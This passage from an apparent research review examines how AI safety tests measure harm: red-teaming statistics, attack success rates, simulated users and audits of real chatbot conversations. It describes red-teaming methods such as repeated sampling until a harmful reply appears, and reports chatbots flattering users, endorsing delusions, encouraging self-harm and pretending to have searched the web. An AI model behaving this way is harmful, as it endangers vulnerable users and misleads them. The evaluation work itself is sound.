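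The benchmarks are repetitive and do not represent everyday use. They also differ from each other about as much as they differ from the real queries, so combining the two benchmarks would not produce a representative test. The gap between 0.18 and 0.057 is less striking than it looks, because prompts on a single theme will be more similar to each other than to a mixture of recipes, homework and computer code. A useful baseline would be how similar the real queries are to one another. If that figure were also about 0.057, benchmark prompts would be, on average, as similar to real queries as real queries are to each other.

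More importantly, these figures do not measure how much the benchmarks differ from genuine attacks. Kaur acknowledges this, noting that a good set of attack prompts could be very unlike ordinary use and very like what attackers write. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none. The DEF CON conversations are public, but they came from volunteers with permission. Companies hold conversations from the accounts they ban, but Anthropic has published mostly totals and selected cases.

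### What a clean result proves

Even with perfectly realistic prompts, a clean result can mean very little. Kaur weighs it with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial gets a harmful output from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. If *n* independent trials all come out clean:

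likelihood ratio = [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Suppose that an unsafe model would do harm on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. An unsafe model would be 0.77 times as likely as an acceptable one to get through 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, without a harmful response. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the test, this result lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%. If the rates were instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio would be 0.07 and the chance would fall to 7%. A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare.

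At the higher pair of rates, even one harmful output in 520 would favour the acceptable model, with a ratio of about 0.15, because we would expect about five from the unsafe model.

The ratio required depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the model is safe. The ratio then has to fall to 0.01. This takes 915 clean prompts if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but 9,204 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

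These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they often are not. Test writers tend to produce groups of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a group will probably refuse the rest. If each group had 25 prompts and the results within it had a correlation of 0.1, a standard approximation implies that 520 prompts would give about as much information as 153 independent ones. Messages are even less independent when a red-teamer adapts each one to the last reply. Under Kaur's rule, 100 such messages from one expert count as one trial, and a second trial would require a different person to start again with nothing carried over from the first.

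One trial can still be valuable if the red-teamer usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates:

| Test | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Clean trials | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 |
| Expert who can tell the models apart | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Expert who barely can | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
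| Expert who succeeds equally often against both | 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

In the last row, the fraction is 0.1/0.1, which stays at 1 however many times the test is repeated. A successful attack wouldn't help distinguish the two kinds of model either, since its likelihood ratio, *q*₁/*q*₀, is 0.9/0.9. It would still prove that this particular failure is possible. But a red team can't use a 90% success rate to show that a model is unusually dangerous unless it also shows that the rate would be lower against an acceptable model.

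A red-teaming test can count a safe model's answer to a harmless request as a successful attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, many of which a perfectly safe model could answer. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

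Estimating *q*₁ requires a *positive control*, a model already known to have the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red-teamers succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a red team failed because the model was safe or because the team was weak. (Even a good control can mislead if the model under test recognises the test and the control doesn't.)

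*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model trained to attack OpenAI's models, and it includes a test that is close to a positive control. The developers collected attacks from the model's training and replayed them against models it had not trained against. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. They can evidently distinguish some models from others, but a true positive control would need a model with a known fault, not just an older one.

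### Comparing attack success rates

Companies and researchers usually summarise red-teaming results with an *attack success rate*, and often use it to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are unsound because the rates estimate different kinds of quantity, estimate them inaccurately, or both.

A common problem is that attack methods are compared after different numbers of attempts. In one study, a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the older method got one response to each request, while the new one got 392, and the request counted as a success if any of them was harmful. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

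Chouldechova and colleagues then tried simple repetition on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. They generated 50 responses to each plain request at a high randomness setting and got at least one harmful response for 83% of the requests. Another team had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attack methods, also counting the best of about 50 responses. The judges in the two studies weren't identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the specialised methods' apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

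Both ways of counting are valid. A success rate for a single response represents someone who asks once and leaves, while the best of 392 represents someone who keeps trying and can recognise a good answer. A tester has to decide which kind of attacker the result should represent, then use the same rule for every system.

The judge can also distort a comparison. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge detects, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

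reported rate = *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because most of the judge's mistakes are false alarms on the first system and misses on the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it is the same for both systems.

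Wan and colleagues found a similar effect in practice. They applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews, while OpenAI Moderation flagged some of its refusals because they mentioned weapons such as bombs. Researchers could therefore conclude that Llama 3 is the safer model if they used only the HarmBench classifier, or the more dangerous one if they used only OpenAI Moderation. The human labels give little reason to prefer either model, though they are also imperfect because they came from a single annotator. Wan and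 colleagues recommend checking whether a conclusion holds under more than one judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that none of this affects red-teaming done only to find failures. A developer can fix a fault without knowing how often it occurs.

### Two directions of error

Results from skilled red-teamers usually overstate what a typical attacker achieves, because the typical attacker knows less, gives up sooner and can't practise with the developer's help. Automated red-teamers can widen this gap. GPT-Red had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers on the attacks its developers compared, although they caution that it isn't better in every respect. It had trained against OpenAI's models, which ordinary criminals can't do. Its success rate is useful for finding and fixing weaknesses, but would poorly predict how often people who try to misuse ChatGPT succeed.

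The same red team can also miss weaknesses that a large group of attackers would find. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing a particular weakness in a model. If 20 red-teamers each make 100 independent attempts, the team has about a 2% chance of finding it. If 100,000 attackers each make ten, at least one of them will almost certainly find it, even if none is as skilled as the red-teamers. The harm rate per attempt would still be tiny, but one success may matter more than the rate if it helps someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

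Real attempts are not independent, which can help either attackers or defenders. Many attackers will try the same obvious things, so a million attempts may explore far less than a million different ones would. Companies can also ban persistent attackers before they succeed. But attackers can share what works. Creo and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers or other advanced users will develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that ordinary people then copy. A typical attacker's success rate could then rise sharply even if neither the attacker's skill nor the model changed.

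## Making simulated users behave more like people

The easiest way to improve a simulated user is to rewrite its instructions. Other methods change the model's training or the information it starts with. Most of these methods have made simulated users more lifelike in some respect, but few studies show that they made test results more accurate.

### Better instructions

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the faults they had found in simulated customers by prompting the simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors. They ran 50 of the shop and airline tasks with both this persona prompt and the standard one.

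The table compares both versions with people on the same tasks. The last two columns show scores calculated from these figures using the User-Sim Index's formula for a single feature. A score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt | Standard score | Persona score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% | 40 | 56 |
| Asking for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1% | 0 | 89 |
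| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% | 92 | 63 |
| Changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% | 80 | 67 |
| Emotional | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 100 | 70 |
| Containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% | 6 | 5 |

Some features became more like those of people and others became less so. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Calibration error, the typical gap between simulated and human success rates at a given level of difficulty, rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

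The figures for uncertainty show that a correction can overshoot. The standard simulator already hedged about as often as people did, so telling it to express uncertainty was likely to make the match worse. A model that gets the same instruction in every conversation may also hedge constantly, whereas people hedge only occasionally.

Fixing a fault can also make the results less accurate if that fault was offsetting another. Suppose a simulated customer gives all the details at once, which raises the agent's success rate by 10 points, but also fails to notice the agent's mistakes, which lowers it by 8. The simulated rate is 2 points too high. If a new prompt makes the customer reveal details gradually and changes nothing else, the rate will be 8 points too low.

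The index fell partly because its formula gives rare features a lot of weight. A drop of 0.6 points in emotional messages lowers the score on that feature by 30 points, while a rise of 14 points in messages with dashes lowers that feature's score by only one because it was already near zero. Calibration error doesn't overweight rare features, but it is unreliable on only 50 tasks. With the standard prompt, GPT-5-mini's calibration error was 0.10 on all 165 tasks and 0.18 on these 50. Zhou and colleagues call the trial small and don't conclude that prompting can't work.

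### Training on real users' messages

A prompted simulator is still a model trained to reply as a helpful assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model called UserLM to produce the user's next message, or a special marker if the user had left.

UserLM was trained on 343,951 real conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details, and UserLM learned to write messages that fitted the summary. In early trials, a model without any stated goal was hard to steer towards a task, while one with a fully detailed goal just repeated it.

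UserLM imitated some human behavior much better than prompted models did. It scored 64 out of 100 on ending conversations when the real user did, while the prompted models scored between 1 and 15. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer the user's multiple-choice question and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to supply one 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM. AI-text detection software gave real users' messages an average 90% chance of being human, UserLM's 80%, and the prompted models' no more than about 3%.

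The team then had simulated users bring maths and programming tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks.

UserLM may have made the tasks harder in ways that real users would not. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also often added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in commands, which GPT-4o rarely did. Real users also leave things out and add requirements, but the study doesn't show whether they do so this often.

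The τ-bench results give reason to doubt that a simulated user is more realistic when the agent succeeds less often. UserLM scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent, and its messages contained an average of 4.8 order numbers or similar identifiers, compared with 2.6 for people. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM than with people, as it did with three other models trained for user simulation or humanlike behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the trouble these user models had following complex role-playing instructions.

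That explanation fits how the team trained UserLM. UserLM learned from brief, general goals, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep track of exact items, preferences and fallback options. It is also small, with 8 billion parameters. Some of its training carried over, since it scored 80.0 for reacting to errors, compared with 72.4 for GPT-4o.

A simulated user in a test involving suicide likewise has to remember a detailed history and write like an ordinary person. One possible advantage of UserLM for such tests is that it may be less likely to soften what an angry or desperate user would write, because it started from a model that probably had no safety training. But it learned from a general population, and Naous and colleagues suggest training it further to represent particular groups.

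### Profiles of real people

Clinicians wrote or checked the characters in the mental-health tests described earlier, but a profile can also come from a real user's conversation. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 paid participants held 909 conversations with nine chatbots, seeking help with either a maths problem or a piece of writing. GPT-4o then read each conversation and described the person's knowledge, preferences, writing habits and way of responding to the chatbot. A simulated user with that profile attempted the same task.

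The team compared the participants' ratings of the chatbots with GPT-4o's ratings of them in the simulated conversations, across 27 combinations of chatbot and type of task. Adding profiles raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. In the maths conversations, the simulated users' average message shrank from 90 words to 24, much closer to the participants' 16. A simulated maths conversation with a profile cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

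For maths, the best profile described only how the person interacted with the chatbot. As the team added other details, the simulator followed these interaction traits less reliably. It also had trouble making grammatical mistakes and avoiding formal mathematical notation, even when the profile told it to.

The higher correlations may exaggerate how well the method would work with new conversations, because Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation whose rating they wanted to reproduce. For example, if a chatbot explains a problem badly and the participant keeps asking for clarification, the profile will describe someone who often asks for clarification, even though the chatbot was to blame. The simulated user will then also ask repeatedly, and the new conversation may get a low rating for the same reason.

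A fairer test would use the profile from one conversation to predict the same person's next one. Participants averaged more than eight conversations each, so the data should allow this for many of them. Even then, a high rank correlation would support using the simulator to rank chatbots, but not to estimate how often they fail.

### Scenarios from documented harm

Researchers can also start from cases in which a chatbot appears to have harmed someone. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot did and what happened to the person, then wrote 120 variations on each case, changing the person's age, gender, income and circumstances. In the resulting 2,160 scenarios, the user's condition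 worsens in stages taken from clinical research.

This method can reveal warning signs that a list of obvious requests would miss. In one scenario, a user describes setting bills to pay automatically, writing down passwords and filing the deed to the house for a niece. Gemma 3, one of the four models tested, praised this as practical and responsible and did not recognise that the user might be preparing for suicide. Across all the scenarios, the judge model, GPT-5-mini, rated 37% of replies as making matters worse.

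However, these simulated users never react to the chatbot, because GPT-5 wrote all their messages in advance and a program sent them in a fixed order. In another scenario, a teenager has shoved a parent, who hit a table and went quiet. Gemma 3 praised the teenager for standing up to the parent, while GPT-5 urged the teenager to call an ambulance and check for breathing. Both models then received the same next message.

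As with the prewritten prompts sent from the invented 13-year-olds' accounts, a good reply can't change the messages that follow, so the measured failure rate could be too high. The judge model also saw a description of each scenario that included the expected harm, which may have led it to rate innocent-looking early replies more harshly.

Documented cases are also extreme. They reach newspapers and courts because someone died or was badly hurt. People who wrote similar messages but suffered milder harm, or none, rarely make the news. Researchers can therefore use the 18 cases to decide which failures to look for, but not to estimate how common those failures are.

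Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge this reporting bias. Writing 120 versions of each case doesn't remove it, because all the versions come from the same 18 cases. The invented details can also create differences. The odds that a reply would help were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults, which could reflect how chatbots treat elderly people or how GPT-5 writes elderly characters.

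### Modelling a state of mind

A profile describes a person but doesn't explain how one feeling leads to another. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) represents each simulated patient as a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside events, with arrows showing which items cause, trigger or reinforce others. For example, anxiety may lead a patient to avoid talking about personal struggles, which deepens their isolation and makes the anxiety worse.

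One language model, the Observer, builds the network from a short profile, and another, the Actor, uses it to play the patient. Some arrows start hidden to represent connections the patient hasn't noticed or won't admit, and these can emerge when the conversation touches on them.

An Actor is hard to train because there is no single correct thing for a patient to say. The team therefore had the Observer reconstruct the network from each practice conversation, and training favoured the conversations whose reconstructed networks most closely matched the original. The team derived its data from 516 published psychotherapy cases.

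This procedure rewards the Actor for behaving as the network implies, whether or not the network is right. If the Observer wrongly assumes that a patient's anger comes from shame, the Actor can earn a high score by acting out the mistake. Li and colleagues accept that a good match doesn't show that the networks capture what drives real people.

The team also asked 30 mental-health professionals and trainees to judge the simulators. Each wrote a profile of a patient with a condition they knew well, then interviewed four simulators playing that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. SimAI had the highest average on four of six ratings, including 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. Participants liked its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb" and "Not sure".

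SimAI scored lower than the best rival on challenging the counsellor (3.63 against 3.90) and on staying in role (3.87 against 4.47). Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour may come across as inconsistency. SimAI's patients did vary more than those of the three rivals when the team ran the same profile repeatedly. This variety is useful for finding failures, but estimating a harm rate requires simulated patients to vary as much as real people do, which the team didn't measure.

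The ratings are good evidence that SimAI can portray a believable patient in a clinical interview, but weaker evidence about chatbot users, who may write differently when no professional is asking the questions. The team then tested three chatbots with 42 simulated users and found GPT-4o the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, but cautioned that these results depend on the simulator's clinical validity.

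### Which people to imitate

A simulator can look more or less human depending on whom researchers compare it with. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play patients with respiratory complaints. Using 21 transcripts, they compared the models' replies with those of human actors who had answered the same questions from a doctor.

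The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. Two models came close, while another averaged nearly 90. All ten models used fewer fillers and hesitations than the actors and stuck more closely to the doctor's last question. No model was the most humanlike on every measure.

The team used actors because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain, and it acknowledges that acted dialogue is "not a perfect gold standard". Fareez, Parikh and colleagues (2022) explain in *A dataset of simulated patient-physician medical interviews* that the actors were senior medical students and resident doctors, not trained standardized patients. They chose which illnesses to portray and were told to answer open questions vaguely and direct questions specifically. They knew which symptoms mattered, and they had no real illness to worry about.

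According to an automatic classifier, 2.6% of the actors' replies expressed fear, compared with 9.5% of the models'. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues interpret the models' more negative tone as a bias. But if real patients expressed fear in, say, 12% of their replies, the models would be closer to real patients than the actors are, and a developer who adjusted a model to match the actors would make it less realistic.

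The people paid to play customers were an imperfect standard for the same reason. A simulator that imitated them perfectly would score 100% on the test while reproducing all their errors.

### Separate conversations for building and testing

Even conversations with real users can mislead researchers who use the same ones to build and test a simulator, because every collection has quirks. Suppose 29% of all users' messages are very short, but the figure is 40% in a collection from 20 people. A developer could adjust a simulator until 40% of its messages are very short too. The simulator would match that collection exactly, but its figure would still be 11 points too high for users in general. The developer could discover this only by testing the simulator against a different collection.

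A simulator can also be built with information from the data used to test it. In the study of virtual patients, annotators wrote the models' instructions using the same transcripts that the team later compared with the models' replies, so some of the similarity in content came from the instructions.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a simulator on users and tasks that weren't used to improve it, so they kept their own participants' conversations out of training. Naous and colleagues split WildChat by user, so that nobody's conversations appeared in both the training and the test data. Splitting it by message would have let UserLM learn a person's habits from some messages and score better when predicting the rest.

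They also tested UserLM on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. UserLM's perplexity was 4.3 on new WildChat users and 7.4 on PRISM. Most of the other models also did worse on PRISM, so its conversations may be harder to predict. Still, a test on WildChat alone would have overstated how well UserLM does elsewhere.

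Testing a simulator on separate data can't correct for a bias that both datasets share. If a developer built a simulator from half of the acted medical interviews and tested it on the other half, medical students and young doctors would be playing the patients in both halves. To check a simulator used to test how chatbots respond to suicide risk, researchers need conversations between chatbots and people who really were at risk.

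## Testing on real conversations and what their records leave out

Companies that run chatbots already have records of many conversations with people at risk, and a few have begun to use these records for testing. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury but got no crisis resources.

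### The Ash audit

Ash has two separate safeguards. The conversational model can reply with a crisis line, usually 988, the American suicide and crisis line. A safety classifier also reads the user's messages and shows a banner with crisis resources if it confirms a risk. The audit looked for conversations in which both failed.

The team drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A judge model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge flagged a conversation that the safety classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement. In September one flag in four readings was enough, but that produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the team required three.

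| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier had missed 80 confirmed cases, and Ash's own replies gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

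Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. But 264 of the 800 were false alarms, and another 456 never went to clinicians because the classifier had caught them. Among the 80 confirmed cases the rate is 3.75%, which is too high for the whole system because it leaves out everyone who saw a banner. If all 456 users the classifier caught were really at risk, the rate would be 0.56%. The failure rate among at-risk users whom the judge flagged is therefore between 0.56% and 3.75%.

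None of this covers conversations the judge failed to flag. To check for those, the team drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and had clinicians read them without seeing the judge's or classifier's results. The clinicians found six conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. When a sample of *n* contains no failures, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which puts the limit for missed cases here at 0.50% of all conversations.

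That limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because only 1% of the conversations involved any risk. A system that failed half of the people at risk would fail in only 0.5% of all its conversations. Finding no failures in the six at-risk conversations is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% in such conversations.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received research funding from the company. The clinicians didn't see the judge's verdicts, which guards against some bias. The team also counted all three failures, even though each had mitigating details. But outsiders can't check the labels, because the transcripts are private.

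Whether Ash gave someone crisis resources also doesn't show whether it prevented harm. In one of the three failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-injure but didn't mention a crisis line, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The audit would count a conversation as a success if Ash gave the number, even if the user never called it.

Real users also wrote things that are hard to put into a benchmark. One user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how urgent they were. Black meant intense thoughts, and red meant being about to act on them. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety classifier didn't flag the messages, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. A test made of single prompts couldn't include this case, because the code means nothing without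 the earlier explanation.

### Correcting the judge's errors

The random sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's count. Under the December rule, the judge flagged 11 of the 600 conversations, including all six that the clinicians had confirmed. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, was therefore 100%. It also flagged five of the other 594, so its *specificity*, the share of other conversations it leaves unflagged, was 99.16%. Solving the earlier formula for a judge's reported rate gives:

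true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a flagged share of 1.83%, the corrected share is (0.0183 + 0.9916 − 1) / (1 + 0.9916 − 1), or 1.0%. False alarms had made risk look almost twice as common as it was.

The formula is useful for the conversations the clinicians didn't read, because for the 600 they did read, it only returns their own count. Across all 20,000 conversations, the judge flagged 482 under the same rule, or 2.41%. The formula corrects this to 1.6%, or about 320 conversations.

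That estimate is shaky because six cases are too few to measure sensitivity well. A judge that catches only 54% of real cases, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, could still catch all six by luck. At that sensitivity, the corrected share would be 2.9%, or about 590 conversations. Uncertainty about specificity matters about as much, even though its interval is much narrower (98.1% to 99.7%), because nearly every conversation involves no risk and could produce a false alarm. With sensitivity kept at 100%, the corrected share ranges from 0.5% to 2.1% across that interval.

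More confirmed cases would narrow the range for sensitivity, but if one conversation in 100 contains a case, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 conversations to find 60.

Stamatis and colleagues make a similar adjustment to the number of failures. They found three in 20,000 conversations and estimate that there could have been about 5.5 if the judge caught only 54% of them. This assumes that the judge misses failures no more often than it misses other cases. But the chatbot may also miss hints that are too faint for the judge to detect, in which case failures would be more common in the conversations the judge missed than in those it caught.

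### Results that can't be subtracted

The same paper reports Ash's results on four published benchmarks. One uses 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Ash gave a potentially harmful response to these prompts 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for six general-purpose models.

The gap between this 6.2% and the audit's 0.38% doesn't show that the benchmark exaggerates the danger, because the two figures measure different things. The benchmark counts harmful content in replies to prompts written to elicit it, while the audit counts conversations in which a user at risk got no crisis resources. A reply that contained both a crisis line and dangerous advice would pass the audit and fail the benchmark. The benchmark also tested the conversational model alone, without the classifier or the banner, and most of its prompts were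 about eating disorders or drugs, which the audit didn't cover.

On the self-harm prompts alone, Ash's rate was 0.4%, close to the audit's 0.38%. This agreement is no more meaningful than the gap was. To measure a simulation's error, the team would have to run simulated users on the complete product, score their conversations for crisis resources, and compare the results with those from real users at similar risk.

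### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Researchers can also ask people for their real conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some came through a survey, others through a support group, and several had already appeared in the press. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The longest conversations in the three simulated mental-health tests had about 40 messages.

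A judge model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked by hand the 81 it had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts. They kept 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The logs are most valuable for extending what the tests cover. One user had the chatbot write a ritual message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot eventually claimed that this had caused "emergent behavior". A test that starts every conversation afresh cannot reproduce this habit.

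These logs, like press reports of chatbot harm and the records of convicted groomers, come only from cases where something went badly wrong, so the percentages don't generalize to all chatbot users. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no signs of delusion.

There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell from the logs whether the chatbots' sycophancy caused the delusions, although it looks like a cause. The chatbots flattered the user or inflated the importance of the user's ideas in more than 70% of their messages, but people who use the same chatbots without coming to harm may receive just as much flattery. Checking this would require logs from people who used the chatbots as heavily and stayed well. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share borderline cases for a similar reason. Conversations that look worrying but end without reported harm could help identify risk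 factors.

### Replaying old conversations

Chat logs record how older models behaved, but researchers can use them to test a newer model by giving it an old conversation up to a certain point and having it write the next reply. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval* with 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the conversations of 18 harmed users. At each user message, they gave the new model the original conversation so far and had it write a reply, which a judge model scored. They then discarded that reply and moved on to the next user message in the original conversation.

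This procedure is flawed because the user's later messages respond to the old chatbot, not to the model being tested. In an invented example, a user writes that the neighbours are sending signals through the radio. The old chatbot agrees, and the user asks how to block them. The new model, replying to the first message, gently questions the idea and suggests talking to a doctor. The test then shows it the old chatbot's agreement, as if it had written that itself, followed by the question about blocking the signals. The user asked that question because the old chatbot had agreed, so nobody knows what they would have written to a chatbot that disagreed.

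As with prewritten messages, a good early reply can't change what follows, so replay can make a better model look worse than it is. Replay can also hide problems. In real use, a user might take offence at the new model's answer and leave, or the new model might gradually encourage dependence in a way the old one never did. Neither can happen in replay, because the old model's replies always replace the new one's.

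The results of such tests need careful interpretation. In the original excerpts, 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious. Most of the chatbots that Moore and colleagues could identify were GPT-4o, but when they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, the figure was 50.3%.

The team chose the excerpts because they contained harmful replies, so new replies sampled from the same model would likely look better. The rerun also lacked any memory of earlier conversations and any instructions the original product may have added. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%, 71 points lower than the original transcripts, but about half of that drop appears when GPT-4o is simply run again. Comparing the two reruns is fairer, and the drop from 50.3% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4 is still large.

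Replay does let researchers study long conversations without inventing them. When the team added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories contain more bad replies for a model to imitate, but even after adjusting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, every 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about four points.

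In December 2025, Anthropic reported a test in which newer Claude models continued real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles, which users had shared through a feedback button. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. In simulated conversations, the figures were 86%, 78% and 56%. Anthropic says this test shows whether a model can recover from an older model's mistakes, not how it would behave from the start of a conversation.

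Results from the two methods differed much more for sycophancy. In Anthropic's simulated audits, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 (lower is better). But when they continued older real conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 changed course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not limited the test to conversations in which the earlier replies were clearly inappropriate, so some may have needed no correction. Even so, the simulated scores alone gave little reason to expect so few corrections.

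### Regenerating a single reply

OpenAI's forecasts of harm in ordinary use, such as the 0.07% for sexual content from GPT-5.6 Sol, rely on replaying real conversations for a single reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, pick a user message at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point and discard the rest. The new model writes one reply, and a judge model scores it. Ending the test there avoids part of the problem with replay, because nobody has to guess how the user would have reacted.

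After releasing a model, OpenAI can run the same judge on its real conversations to check whether the forecast was right. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. They found that the forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts, where both methods could be used and the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption mainly for the rates that changed.

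The largest prediction error was for a fault in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference from the real rate had to come from the test setup. The team then compared those replies with those GPT-5.4 had written in GPT-5.2's conversations, to isolate the effect of using another model's history. The setup caused the biggest errors, and with a perfect setup the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

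This is encouraging for single replies, at least between two closely related models. It doesn't show that the method would capture a harm that builds up as user and chatbot adapt to each other. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. But their judge assessed only the last reply, and few ordinary conversations resemble those of the 19 harmed users.

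Real conversations also give a model fewer cues that it is being tested. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The rate for regenerated replies was close to that for real conversations.

### What never enters the records

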